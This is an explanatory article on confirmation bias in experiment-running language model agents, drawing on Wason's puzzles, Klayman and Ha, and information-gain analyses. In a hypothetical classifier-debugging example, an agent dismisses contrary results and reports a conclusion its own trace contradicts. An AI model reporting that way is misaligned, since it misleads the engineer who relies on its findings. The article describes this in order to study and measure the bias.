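# Confirmation bias and positive test strategies in language model agents that run experiments

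## What confirmation bias means for an agent that runs experiments

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than sixty years, often with puzzles in which a person has to discover a hidden rule. It can also affect language model agents. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that lets such a model act, by running code, starting a training job or querying another system, and then feeds the outcome back to it. Some agents do research by coming up with an explanation, running an experiment on it and deciding what to try next. At each step, they can favour their own explanation more than it deserves.

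AI companies already give agents a good deal of this work. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, with none of the measured work fully autonomous (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the share was under 1% in February, and a separate Claude model rated the work.

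### One agent's experiment loop

Take an invented but ordinary case. A small image classifier scored 91% on Monday and 84% on Tuesday, and repeat runs normally differ by less than a point. Two things changed overnight: the learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large a step the classifier takes at each stage of training) and the version of the training data. An engineer asks an agent to find the cause. The agent then goes round a loop:

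1. It proposes a hypothesis, H: the new schedule causes the drop.
2. It chooses a test, say another training run with the new schedule.
3. It reads the result. The run ends at 84%, and the agent writes down what that means for H.
4. It revises, which can mean keeping H, changing it or dropping it.
5. It stops and reports, or it goes round again.

Suppose the new data lower the score whatever the schedule. This is the true rule, R, which produces the results but which the agent can't see. A run with the new schedule is a *positive test*, because H predicts a drop in that case. A run with the old schedule is a *negative test*, because H predicts no drop. If the agent trains only on the new data, every run with the new schedule ends at 84% and makes H look more likely, but a single run with the old schedule would also end at 84% and refute H. A positive test can refute a hypothesis too, as training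 with the new schedule on Monday's data would have done here. The next section explains when this works. An agent that tends to choose positive tests follows a *positive test strategy*, which is not in itself an error.

Confirmation bias can enter at any step. Before any run starts, the agent's first hypothesis may keep it from considering the rival hypothesis about the data. The agent may choose only runs that it expects to support its hypothesis. If a result contradicts the hypothesis, the agent may misread it, or read it correctly and carry on as before. It may also stop too soon, after two or three supporting results.

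The base model is the language model inside the agent, without the surrounding software (elsewhere, the term often means a model before fine-tuning). The scaffold is the software that prompts the model, runs its tools and returns the results. A trace is the full record of an agent's steps, tool calls and written reasoning. In thinking mode, the model writes out reasoning before it answers. The distinction between base model and scaffold matters because a one-sided set of tests may come from the scaffold rather than the model. For example, a scaffold that requests "a run to confirm this" after every hypothesis will get confirming runs from almost any model.

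### Wason's 2-4-6 study

The classic laboratory version of this loop is a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time, that the numbers 2-4-6 conformed to a simple rule. They had to discover the rule by writing down other triples, each with a reason for choosing it. After each triple, Wason told them whether it conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, he told them so, and they continued until they found the right one, gave up or had used 45 minutes. The triples, reasons and answers stayed in front of them on a record sheet, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

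The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Wason picked it because the guesses that 2-4-6 suggests, such as "increasing by two" or "consecutive even numbers", are all special cases of it. Someone who tests "increasing by two" with 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and 99-101-103 will hear yes every time, however many such triples they test. To discover that the guess is wrong, they need to test a triple it rules out, such as 1-17-23, which also gets a yes.

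A "no" does not by itself refute a hypothesis. The triple 6-4-2 breaks the true rule, but the hypothesis "increasing by two" also predicts a "no", so the answer doesn't count against it. A test is negative if the hypothesis predicts a "no", regardless of the actual answer.

Six of the 29 people gave the right rule at their first announcement, 22 gave a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The six tried an average of 8 triples before their first announcement, compared with 3.68 for the 22. For 18 of the 22, the reason for their first triple was at least part of the rule they announced.

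*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapted Wason's puzzle for language models, counts 21 of his 29 participants as eventual successes. But 15 of those 21 needed Wason to tell them that a rule they were confident in was wrong. Wason remarked that in real life no authority passes judgement on an inference. An agent that blames the schedule in its report to the engineer gets no correction unless somebody checks. For unsupervised research, the closer analogue is therefore the 6 in 29 (21%) who succeeded without being corrected. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Positive Bias* gives the same success rate for the task.

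Wason considered two innocent explanations for the wrong announcements. People might have announced a rule just to get out of the room, which he thought unlikely because they seemed highly motivated and were surprised to be wrong. Or they might have been used to number-series questions, where only one continuation counts as correct. He did not really rule out the second explanation for the first announcement, but argued that the strategy tended to keep people from the right rule, whatever had led them to adopt it. Better evidence that the puzzle was not simply a trick comes from the nine people who announced two or more wrong rules. After the first rejection, they knew that an obvious rule could be false even after several yes answers, and they still announced another wrong one.

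### Counting the tests that could go against the hypothesis

Wason also measured how people tested. He compared each reason a person wrote down with the triple it was written for and every later triple, and counted how many were incompatible (I) and compatible (C) with the reason. The *I:C ratio* is the first count divided by the second. Its mean was 1.79 for the six people who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong.

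A ratio is awkward to picture, so it helps to turn it into a share of all tests. If r = I/C, then the incompatible share is

I / (I + C) = r / (1 + r).

That gives 1.79/2.79, or 64% negative tests, for the people who were right the first time, and 0.24/1.24, or 19%, for the rest. The pattern was weaker in the second round, where people whose second announcement was right had a mean ratio of 0.50 (33%) and those whose second announcement was wrong had 0.19 (16%). This difference was just short of statistical significance.

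Hardly anyone was close to the 19% average. Fifteen of the 22 never wrote down a triple that conflicted with any of their reasons, so the average comes entirely from the other seven.

Both percentages are also less precise than they look, partly because Wason averaged people's ratios, and the average of ratios is not the ratio of the totals. If one person runs three negative tests and one positive, and another runs one negative and three positive, half of their tests are negative. But their negative-to-positive ratios are 3 and 0.33, which average 1.67, and the formula converts that to 63% negative.

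The other, deeper problem is that Wason compared each reason with all later triples, so a person can score well just by moving from one idea to the next. In his first published protocol, a third-year student found the rule in nine minutes. She tried 8-10-12 ("even numbers increasing in two's"), then 2-6-10 ("even numbers increasing in four's"), and some triples later 1-17-23 ("ascending numbers"). Each of her nine triples fits the reason written beside it, so by that comparison she ran no negative tests. Wason's index still counts many of the triples as incompatible because they broke her earlier reasons.

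We can't tell from the record whether she was trying to refute anything. *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson's (1998) long review of the psychological research, recounts an objection that Wetherick raised in 1962. Someone who writes 3-5-7 may be hoping to support "increasing by two" or to rule out "even numbers ascending", and the triple is the same either way. Wason replied with further analyses and new experiments, in which some participants evidently understood falsification (finding a result that contradicts a hypothesis) and many did not.

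An experimenter can require a model to state a hypothesis before every test, as Jhaveri and colleagues did. The model states its guess at the rule, proposes a triple, learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule, and guesses again, for up to 45 rounds. They use a language model to translate each guess into a short Python function, then run the proposed triple through it to label the test compatible or incompatible with the guess. Their ratio, r, is the total number of incompatible (negative) tests across all games divided by the total number of compatible ones. Because r uses totals instead of averaged ratios, r/(1+r) gives the actual share of negative tests. For the same reason, r is not on the same scale as Wason's 1.79, so a model's 0.6 does not mean it is a third as open-minded as a successful undergraduate.

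### Three habits under one name

Nickerson uses "confirmation bias" as an umbrella term for several ways of supporting a belief whose truth is in question. He distinguishes it from deliberately building a case, as a lawyer does, because the bias is usually unwitting and occurs even when people have no stake in the answer. The concept can therefore be applied to agents without assuming that an agent wants its hypothesis to be true. Three of the habits he describes matter for the experiment loop: selective search, slanted interpretation and failure to revise. An agent can have any one of them without the other two.

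Selective search is bias in which tests the agent runs. The agent with the broken classifier trains five times with the new schedule on the new data, gets 84% each time, and reports that the schedule is to blame. It has read every number correctly. It would drop H if it saw a run with the old schedule that also ended at 84%, but it never made that run. Its five results are very weak evidence for H. Nickerson explains why with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. If a drop is 95% likely when the schedule is the cause and also 95% likely when the data are, the ratio is 1. Multiplying the ratios for all five results still gives 1, so the evidence does not change the odds between the two explanations. The results seem to support H only to someone who ignores how likely they would be if H were false.

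People can interpret evidence in a biased way even when they didn't search for it. Nickerson describes an experiment by Darley and Gross (1983) in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. People who believed that the child came from a well-off home rated her performance above her grade level, and people who believed the opposite rated it below. An agent makes the same mistake if it runs the old schedule, which is a good negative test, gets 84%, and notes "within normal variation" after calling the same score a clear drop when H predicted one. If it judged both results by the same standard, it would give up H.

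An agent that fails to revise its hypothesis may still record the correct conclusion. It writes "the old schedule also gives 84%, so the schedule is not the cause" in its trace, then blames the schedule anyway in its final report, perhaps under the name "schedule-related instability". Wason saw people do this. One participant announced that the numbers must ascend in regular steps. After Wason told him this was wrong, he announced, without trying another triple, that the first number is arbitrary, the second is larger, and the third exceeds the second by as much as the second exceeds the first, which is the same rule. Three participants immediately reworded a rejected rule in this way, and three gave one rule in different words across successive announcements. Wason guessed that changing the description made them think they had changed the rule, and he compared this to blaming a failed spell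 on how somebody pronounced it.

These habits show up in different parts of a trace. To detect selective search, a reader has to check what H predicted for each run. Detecting slanted interpretation requires comparing the raw outputs with the agent's notes on them. Detecting failure to revise requires comparing the hypothesis before and after a contrary result and checking whether it was merely reworded. The habits also need different fixes. An instruction to run more negative tests would have helped the agent that made the same run five times, but it would not help an agent that dismisses every unwelcome score as noise.

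The I:C ratio measures only which tests an agent picks. Jhaveri and colleagues use it as their measure of confirmation bias, while acknowledging that a positive test strategy does not necessarily amount to bias. Yudkowsky draws a firmer distinction, reserving "positive bias" for the habit of testing only examples that should fit, as distinct from trying to preserve one's initial belief. That distinction seems right for agents too, because a low ratio doesn't show whether an agent would have abandoned its hypothesis if one of its tests had failed.

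## When a positive test can refute a hypothesis

Wason chose the rule in his puzzle so that only a negative test could refute people's usual guesses, but it is just as easy to make up a puzzle in which only a positive test can. Klayman and Ha (1987) therefore argued, in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, that it is wrong to conclude from the puzzle that people should run more negative tests.

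They trace the confusion to the phrase "seeking disconfirmation", which can mean testing cases where H predicts a "no" or testing the cases most likely to prove H wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended looking for the cases most likely to prove a theory wrong, but psychologists after Wason mostly counted how often people tested cases where H predicts a "no". In Wason's puzzle both approaches lead to the same tests, but elsewhere they can conflict.

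### Five relations between H and R

H is the set of cases that should get a "yes" if the hypothesis is right, and R is the set of cases that actually do. A positive test refutes the hypothesis when a case inside H gets a "no" because it is outside R, and a negative test does so when a case outside H gets a "yes" because it is inside R. Whether such cases exist depends on which of five ways the two sets overlap. In the table, H is always "increasing by two" and R varies.

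| Relation | R | Can a positive test refute H? | Can a negative test refute H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | increasing by two | no | no |
| H too narrow | any increasing numbers | no | yes: 1-2-3 gets a "yes" |
| H too broad | consecutive even numbers | yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | no |
| Partial overlap | three even numbers | yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | yes: 4-6-2 gets a "yes" |
| Disjoint | decreasing numbers | yes, every time | yes: 9-5-1 gets a "yes" |

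In Wason's puzzle, the guess H and the rule R can't be disjoint, because the starting triple 2-4-6 fits both. If H is identical to R, every test comes out as predicted, but those results prove H only if someone can check every case.

Klayman and Ha give a more everyday example, in which a manufacturer believes that television commercials are the way to sell its products. If any visual medium would work, H is too narrow. The commercials keep succeeding, so the manufacturer finds the mistake only by paying for an advertisement that it expects to flop, such as one in a magazine. If only prime-time television works, H is too broad. Advertisements outside television fail, as H predicts, so only a television commercial outside prime time can reveal the error. If humour is what works, H and R partly overlap, and the manufacturer could learn this from a serious commercial that fails or a funny magazine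 advertisement that succeeds.

The agent with the broken classifier was also in a case of partial overlap. Two schedules and two versions of the data make four possible runs. H predicted a drop in both runs with the new schedule, while R produced a drop in both runs with the new data. Only the positive test on Monday's data could refute H, and the agent kept running the other one. An instruction never to run the same test twice might have led it to the test it needed, even without mentioning negative tests.

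### The chance that each kind of test refutes H

An agent that is choosing a test doesn't know R, so it can't look up the right row of the table. It may still be able to judge which kind of test is more likely to refute H. Klayman and Ha compare two probabilities:

- For a positive test, the chance of refutation is P(not R | H), the share of cases inside H that lie outside R.
- For a negative test, it is P(R | not H), the share of cases outside H that lie inside R.

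Both assume that the tester picks at random among cases of that kind. The triples of whole numbers from 1 to 20 show how much they can differ. There are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 of these triples, of which 1,140 are ascending and 16 rise by two at each step.

Let the hypothesis H be "rising by two" and the true rule R be "ascending". A positive test never refutes H. A random negative test refutes it with probability (1,140 − 16) / (8,000 − 16) = 1,124 / 7,984, or about 14%. The other 86% of negative tests are triples like 5-3-1, which break both rules. So even though the puzzle was built to reward negative tests, a random one usually fails to refute H, and five have only a 53% chance of refuting it at least once.

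If the two are swapped, so that H is "ascending" and R is "rising by two", a positive test refutes H with probability 1,124 / 1,140, or 98.6%, and a negative test never does. An agent that had learned from Wason's puzzle to run only negative tests would never discover that H is wrong.

In both examples, one set contains the other. Suppose instead that H and R are the same size and both rare, each containing 100 of 1,000 items, with 60 items in common. H is then wrong about 40 of the 100 items inside it and 40 of the 900 outside it. If items are picked at random, a positive test refutes H 40% of the time and a negative test 4.4% of the time. The first refutation therefore takes an average of 2.5 positive tests, or 22 to 23 negative ones.

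The general relation follows from counting the errors on each side:

P(not R | H) × P(H) − P(R | not H) × (1 − P(H)) = P(H) − P(R).

If H and R both cover a share p of all cases, the right-hand side is zero, and

P(not R | H) / P(R | not H) = (1 − p) / p.

With p = 0.1 the ratio is 9, which matches 40% against 4.4%. Positive tests are more likely to refute H whenever p is below one half. This is also true if H is larger than R but covers no more than half of all cases. If H is smaller than R, which test is more likely to refute it depends on the numbers. In *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, a survey of the psychological research, McKenzie describes the conditions that favor positive tests as trying to predict something rare with an H that covers about as many cases as R.

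Wason's puzzle meets the first condition, since only about one triple in seven is ascending. It badly fails the size condition, because "ascending" covers 71 times as many of these triples as "rising by two", and this mismatch makes positive tests useless there.

Klayman and Ha think that both conditions are common outside the laboratory. People usually want to explain illnesses, accidents and other exceptions, and when something is common they tend to ask why it is sometimes absent. If 80% of a population had some disease, researchers would probably ask what makes the other 20% immune. Rarity is also a fair assumption for much of agents' work, because most changes to a program do not cause a given failure. The size condition is less safe, because a hypothesis based on a few similar examples can easily include features they share by accident. The hypothesis is then too narrow, as it was for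 the people who started from 2-4-6.

An agent can also choose a case that it knows has the property and check whether H covers it. Klayman and Ha call this a positive target test and count it as part of the positive test strategy. Its chance of refuting H is P(not H | R). With H as "rising by two" and R as "ascending", that is 1,124 / 1,140 again, so a person who could look at one random ascending triple would almost certainly see that H was wrong. Positive target tests find the same errors as negative tests, but they search only inside R, which is usually much smaller than the set that negative tests search. The agent with the broken classifier could have searched old logs for other drops of this size and checked which schedule each run had used.

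The test more likely to refute a hypothesis is not always the better choice, because one kind of error can do much more harm than the other. A personnel director who worries mostly about hiring incompetent people should check how the people hired perform, which is a positive test of the hiring rule. A doctor screening for a dangerous infectious disease should worry more about missed cases, and should therefore re-examine people whom the screening cleared. Sometimes only one kind of test is practical. A university can see how its admitted students do, but to find out how rejected applicants would have done, it would have to admit some of them. An agent that filters training data and inspects only the examples it kept gets similarly one-sided evidence, although it could easily inspect the discarded ones too.

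### Expected information gain

The chance of refutation concerns one hypothesis at a time, and an agent often has several in mind. *Expected information gain* is the average drop in uncertainty about the hypotheses that a test will bring, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. For hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is the entropy

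−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ...).

The expected gain of a test is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

Suppose an agent considers three rules equally likely: "rising by two", "ascending evens" (three even numbers in increasing order) and "ascending". The entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. If the agent tests 1-2-3, a "yes" has probability 1/3 and leaves only "ascending", so no uncertainty remains. A "no" has probability 2/3 and leaves two equally likely rules, or one bit of entropy. The average remaining entropy is 0.667 bits, so the expected gain is 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits. The table gives the same calculation for other triples, and the chance of refuting "rising by two" if that rule is false and the other two are equally likely.

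| Triple | "Rising by two" predicts | "Ascending evens" predicts | "Ascending" predicts | Expected gain (bits) | Chance of refuting "rising by two" if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0% |
| 1-3-5 | yes | no | yes | 0.918 | 50% |
| 1-2-3 | no | no | yes | 0.918 | 50% |
| 2-4-8 | no | yes | yes | 0.918 | 100% |
| 5-3-1 | no | no | no | 0 | 0% |

If an agent's working hypothesis is "rising by two", 1-3-5 is a positive test and 5-3-1 is a negative one. The positive test is as informative as any test can be here, because the candidate rules predict different answers to it. They all predict the same answer to 5-3-1, so the agent would learn nothing from that test. How informative a test is depends on whether the rules' predictions differ, regardless of which rule the agent favours.

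The last two columns rank the tests differently. The triples 1-2-3 and 2-4-8 are equally informative, but 2-4-8 settles whether "rising by two" is right, while 1-2-3 settles whether "ascending" is right. An agent that favours "rising by two" and wants to try to refute it should prefer 2-4-8. An agent that just wants to narrow down the list of rules can use either. Nelson, Crupi and colleagues say that researchers have rarely considered how falsification relates to measures of information, and they show that a model close to information gain can produce behaviour resembling falsification.

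However, the agent can only calculate a test's expected gain over the rules it has thought of. Without "ascending" on the list, 1-2-3 has an expected gain of zero, because both remaining rules predict a "no". But if "ascending" is the true rule, testing 1-2-3 would show that both are wrong. An agent can therefore choose the test with the highest expected gain every time and still never consider a rule outside its list.

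Answers in most experiments are noisier than the ones Wason gave. McKenzie explains the noisy case with an invented planet that has equal numbers of two creatures, Gloms and Fizos. Of the Gloms, 90% gurgle a lot, 10% wear hula hoops and 72% play the harmonica. For the Fizos, the figures are 50%, 50% and 68%. Someone who suspects that a creature is a Glom may ask it one question. Asking about gurgling is a positive test and asking about hula hoops is a negative test. Both have an expected gain of about 0.15 bits, so preferring the positive test here loses no expected information. Asking about the harmonica is also a positive test, but its expected gain is only about 0.001 bits. According to McKenzie, people mostly choose questions that separate the two groups well, and they also tend to prefer positive tests.

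With noise, even the best available hypothesis will fail some of its tests, so a single failure no longer refutes it. Klayman and Ha measure the value of a noisy test by how far it should move the tester's confidence in H on average, in either direction:

expected change = 2 × (chance that the prediction fails − chance that it would fail even if H were the best available hypothesis) × confidence in H.

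Say an agent gives H a 50% chance. It expects a positive test to fail 20% of the time overall, and 5% of the time from noise alone if H is true. The expected change in its confidence is 2 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.15. A failure would cut its confidence to 12.5%, and a pass would raise it to about 59%. If the agent expects a negative test to fail only 6% of the time, with the same noise, the expected change is 0.01. The better test is the one whose chance of failure is furthest above its chance of failing from noise alone. When the noise is equal for both tests, this is the test more likely to fail, as it was without noise.

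### When positive testing is the best policy

Two later analyses go further than Klayman and Ha and prove that, under certain assumptions, running positive tests is the best or nearly the best strategy.

Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, consider hypotheses about a sequence, each of which predicts exactly one next event. They prove that a positive test of the most probable hypothesis maximises both expected information gain and the chance of falsifying that hypothesis. In an invented example, an agent that has seen 2, 4, 6 gives a 50% chance to "add two", which predicts 8, 30% to "add the last two numbers", which predicts 10, and 20% to "repeat from the start", which predicts 2. Asking whether the next number is 8 has a 50% chance of refuting "add two", because any other number would refute it. Asking about 10 or 2 refutes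 "add two" only if the answer is "yes", which has a 30% chance for 10 and a 20% chance for 2. The expected information gains from asking about 8, 10 and 2 are 1, 0.88 and 0.72 bits, so the positive test of "add two" is best by both standards.

The proof assumes that the tester predicts the next event according to Bayes' rule and tests the hypothesis it considers most probable. The paper supports both assumptions with four experiments on people, but those experiments are not evidence that a language model meets them. A more important limit is that the proof covers only hypotheses that predict a single next event. It therefore does not cover Wason's rule, "ascending", which allows any larger number to come next.

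*Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse* (Perfors and Navarro, 2009) drops that restriction and considers a learner who faces many possible rules but can think of only a few at once. If all the rules are equally likely, the ideal test is one for which exactly half of them predict a "yes". With 128 rules, a learner who has the full list can find such tests and narrow the list to one rule in seven questions. A learner who has only seven of the rules in mind can't tell how a test would split the other 121.

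Suppose the rules are *sparse*, each covering only a small share of cases, say 20%. Then about 24 of the 121 hidden rules will predict a "yes" to any given test, far fewer than half. The learner can get slightly closer to half by choosing a case for which the seven rules in mind also predict a "yes". About 31 of the 128 rules then predict a "yes", and the test gains roughly 0.80 bits, compared with 0.70 if all seven predict a "no". In a simulation with these numbers, Perfors and Navarro found that positive testing eliminated rules faster than negative testing, and that splitting the seven known rules in half was slightly better than positive testing at identifying the right rule.

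Their argument assumes that the rules are sparse, that they are independent of one another, and that the learner is not considering most of them. Without the third assumption, the case for positive testing fails. In the three-rule table above, for example, the agent has the whole list in front of it, so it learns nothing from testing 8-10-12, which fits every rule. This limits how well the defence applies to language models. A person can keep only a handful of rules in memory, but an agent in thinking mode can write out thirty rival rules and look for a test that distinguishes between them, though its list may still omit the right one.

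Perfors and Navarro have some evidence for sparsity. They asked 16 people to list rules that pick out numbers between 1 and 1,000, and got 70 different rules. Among the rules that at least two people listed, 83% covered a fifth of the numbers or less. However, "even numbers" and "odd numbers" were among the most popular rules, and each covers half. Every sparse rule also has an opposite that is not sparse, such as "not a prime number". Perfors and Navarro reply that these opposites take longer to express, so people probably consider them less likely from the start.

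The advantage of positive testing depends mostly on the assumption that rules are independent. If they are, and each covers 20% of cases, a positive test refutes a wrong hypothesis 80% of the time and a negative test only 20% of the time. Perfors and Navarro present Wason's puzzle as a task in which positive testing is optimal, but this seems too generous. Nearly all the rules that 2-4-6 brings to mind are special cases of the true rule, "ascending", so they are not independent of it, and a positive test can never refute them. The proof shows that positive testing works well on average over a large collection of unrelated rules, but not that it works well for an agent whose hypotheses all came from the same few examples.

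### Severe tests

A *severe test* is one that H would probably fail if H were false. To be useful, it should also be one that H would probably pass if true, since a test that every hypothesis fails can't distinguish true ones from false ones. McKenzie gives a good example, though he doesn't use the term. A forecaster in San Diego, where it rarely rains, predicts sunshine one day and rain the next, and is right both times. The correct forecast of rain is much better evidence of skill. Suppose it rains on one day in twenty. Someone guessing at random will be right about 95% of the time when predicting sunshine and about 5% of the time when predicting rain. If a skilled forecaster's rain predictions come true 90% of the time, a correct one has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 in favour of skill, while the ratio for a correct prediction of sunshine is barely above 1.

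The severity of a test depends on what would be true if H were false. The triple 1-3-5 is a severe test of "rising by two" if the main rival is "ascending evens", but it doesn't test it if the main rival is "ascending". In the classifier example, running the new schedule on Monday's data is a severe test against the rival that the data cause the drop, but a weak test against the rival that something else about the new training setup causes it, since that would lower the score in this run too. An agent therefore can't tell how severe its test is until it has named at least one rival.

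A weak test does no harm if the agent treats it as weak. McKenzie argues that positive testing in general can be inefficient, but leads to overconfidence only if testers forget how they chose their evidence. On this view, it was fine for Wason's participants to try triples that fitted their guesses, but they were wrong to feel sure afterwards, when they had done nothing to rule out a broader rule. An agent that has tested only a new schedule avoids this mistake if it reports "five runs with the new schedule scored 84%, and I haven't yet tried the old one".

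### What a fair measurement of bias has to record

If an agent in a number puzzle believes "ascending" when the rule is "rising by two", a positive first test has a 98.6% chance of exposing the error. If it believes "rising by two" when the rule is "ascending", a positive first test has no chance of doing so. The I:C ratio after that test is 0 either way, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. A fair measurement has to record the hypothesis H before each test and how it related to the rule R at that point. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) record both for language models in *FALSIFYBENCH*, although they still call the share of positive tests "confirmation bias".

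Whether a test is positive or negative depends on which hypothesis the evaluator scores it against. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's puzzle by Tweney and colleagues (1980), who called ascending triples "DAX" and all others "MED" instead of answering "yes" and "no". People did much better at this version, though they ran even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of each. A positive test of a guess about MED can easily refute a guess about DAX, so an evaluator who knows only one of the agent's hypotheses may mislabel the test.

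The record should also include the tests the agent could have run but didn't. If every available test had an expected information gain near zero, choosing a weak one is not evidence of bias. If the agent ran 8-10-12 when it could have run 1-2-3 with the same resources, it gave up 0.918 bits of expected information. When experiments are noisy, the evaluator also has to know how often a result would contradict a correct hypothesis. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell an agent that sensibly repeats a surprising run from one that refuses to accept the result.

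Finally, the evaluator needs the agent's confidence before and after each result, because an agent can choose a fair test and still interpret the result unfairly. McKenzie reports an example from Slowiaczek and colleagues (1992), who asked people about creatures like the Gloms and Fizos. For a question like the one about hula hoops, a "no" should have raised confidence in "Glom" from 50% to 64%, and a "yes" should have lowered it to 17%. People's confidence actually rose to 62% after a "no" and fell to 27% after a "yes". They responded almost correctly to the answer that supported the hypothesis but too weakly to the answer that went against it, which an evaluator could not have found by counting their questions.

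This is easiest when the evaluator knows R, as in a puzzle or an experiment with a planted cause. In open research nobody knows R, and the best substitute is to score each test against a list of rival explanations. Someone other than the agent should add to that list, because the agent may miss some explanations, and a test won't lose points for ignoring explanations that aren't listed.

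## Choosing cards to test a conditional rule

In the number puzzle, an evaluator has to work out what a person's hypothesis was and which tests they did not choose. Wason's *selection task*, which he introduced in 1966, avoids both problems because the experimenter supplies the hypothesis and offers exactly four tests.

Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7. The rule is "if there is a vowel on one side, then there is an even number on the other". A participant has to pick the cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. Psychologists write the rule as "if P, then Q", which makes A the P card, K the not-P card, 2 the Q card and 7 the not-Q card.

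Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other breaks the rule. The logical choice is A and 7, because the A might have an odd number behind it and the 7 might have a vowel. The K can't break the rule, because the rule applies only to vowels. The 2 can't break it either, since a vowel behind it would fit the rule and a consonant would be irrelevant.

Few people choose the correct cards, A and 7. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, cite an early count in which 46% of people chose A and 2, 33% chose A alone and 4% chose A and 7. In Klayman and Ha's terms, turning the A is a positive test and turning the 2 is a positive target test, so the usual choice follows a positive test strategy. The A is a good test, and the mistake is leaving out the 7.

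### Confirming, matching or gathering information

Wason attributed the usual choice to confirmation bias, in which people look for a vowel with an even number because that would support the rule. *Matching Bias in Conditional Reasoning* (Evans, 1998) describes a rival explanation, *matching bias*, which is a tendency to see a case as relevant when its wording matches the rule. On this view, people given "if there is an A, then there is a 3" pick the A and the 3 because the rule mentions them.

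Oaksford and Chater argue that the usual choice may not be a mistake. They assume the tester wants to know whether P and Q are linked in general, and is comparing the hypothesis that every P comes with a Q against the hypothesis that P and Q are unrelated. The best card is then the one with the highest expected information gain.

Suppose that a tenth of cards have P, that a tenth of the cards without P have Q, and that the two hypotheses are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the rule holds, the chance of finding P behind the Q card is

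0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 53%.

If P and Q are unrelated, the chance of finding P is 10%. Finding P would raise the probability of the rule from 50% to 84%, and not finding it would lower it to 34%. These results have probabilities of 31% and 69%, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.84 bits and the expected information gain is 0.16 bits.

A P behind the not-Q card would refute the rule. But P is rare, and it can be there only if the rule is false, so the chance of finding it is 5%. Otherwise, the probability that the rule is true rises only from 50% to 53%. The expected information gain is 0.05 bits, less than a third of the gain from the Q card.

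The table gives the same calculation for all four cards, first with both shares at a tenth and then with both at a half. The last column shows the average share of people who chose each card across 34 versions of the task, with 845 participants, whose results Oaksford and Chater pooled.

| Card | Gain if P and Q are rare (bits) | Gain if they are common (bits) | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
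| P | 0.76 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Q | 0.16 | 0.02 | 62% |
| not-Q | 0.05 | 0.31 | 25% |
| not-P | 0 | 0 | 16% |

When P and Q are rare, the ranking of the cards matches how often people choose them. When P and Q are common, the top two cards are the ones logic prescribes. The same paper gives an everyday example of the rare case. To find out whether eating tripe makes people sick, it is reasonable to ask some sick people whether they ate tripe. Asking healthy people could refute the idea, but you would have to ask many of them, because hardly anyone eats tripe.

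There is some direct evidence that the rarity of P affects which cards people turn. Kirby (1994) told people that a computer had printed cards with a number from 0 to 1,000 on one side and a plus or minus on the other. When P was "0", 49% turned the not-Q card, compared with 73% when P was "any number from 1 to 1,000".

An obvious difficulty is that even numbers aren't rare. In *Optimal data selection* (2003), Oaksford and Chater reply that people who are unsure of the probabilities fall back on everyday experience, where most categories, such as tables, cars or gorillas, include very few things. A revised version of their model fitted 33 of the 34 experiments acceptably, with an average probability of 0.22 for P and 0.27 for Q. The more basic objection is that the rule may concern only the four cards on the table, in which case the back of the 2 can't make it false, however rare vowels are.

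### What happens when the rule contains "not"

All three explanations predict the same choice for "if A, then 3". Their predictions differ when the rule contains a negation, as in "if A, then not 3" with cards showing A, B, 3 and 4. The 4 now fits the second half of the rule, so someone looking for support should pick A and 4. Someone who matches should still pick A and 3, which is now also the logical choice. Oaksford and Chater also predict A and 3, because "not 3" covers most numbers and is therefore no longer rare.

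In *Matching bias in the selection task is not eliminated by explicit negations*, Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008) gave 1,326 people one rule each over the internet. The letters and numbers varied, but the table shows them all as A, B, 3 and 4.

| Rule | Logic | Confirmation bias | Matching bias | Information gain | Chose A | Chose B | Chose 3 | Chose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | A, 4 | A, 3 | A, 3 | A, 3 | 72% | 17% | 50% | 19% |
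| If A, then not 3 | A, 3 | A, 4 | A, 3 | A, 3 | 77% | 13% | 56% | 18% |
| If not A, then 3 | B, 4 | B, 3 | A, 3 | B, 3 | 33% | 63% | 45% | 33% |
| If not A, then not 3 | B, 3 | B, 4 | A, 3 | B, 3 | 40% | 52% | 50% | 33% |

Confirmation bias explains these results poorly. About half of the participants chose the 3 card under every rule, whether it could support the rule or refute it. Matching explains this, but it explains the letter choices less well, because most participants correctly switched from A to B when the rule said "not A".

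The share of people who chose exactly the right two cards rose from 4% for "if A, then 3" to 41% for "if A, then not 3". The extra word is very unlikely to have improved their logic that much. Their habit happened to lead them to the right card, so a correct choice in this task is not enough to show that someone was looking for a refutation.

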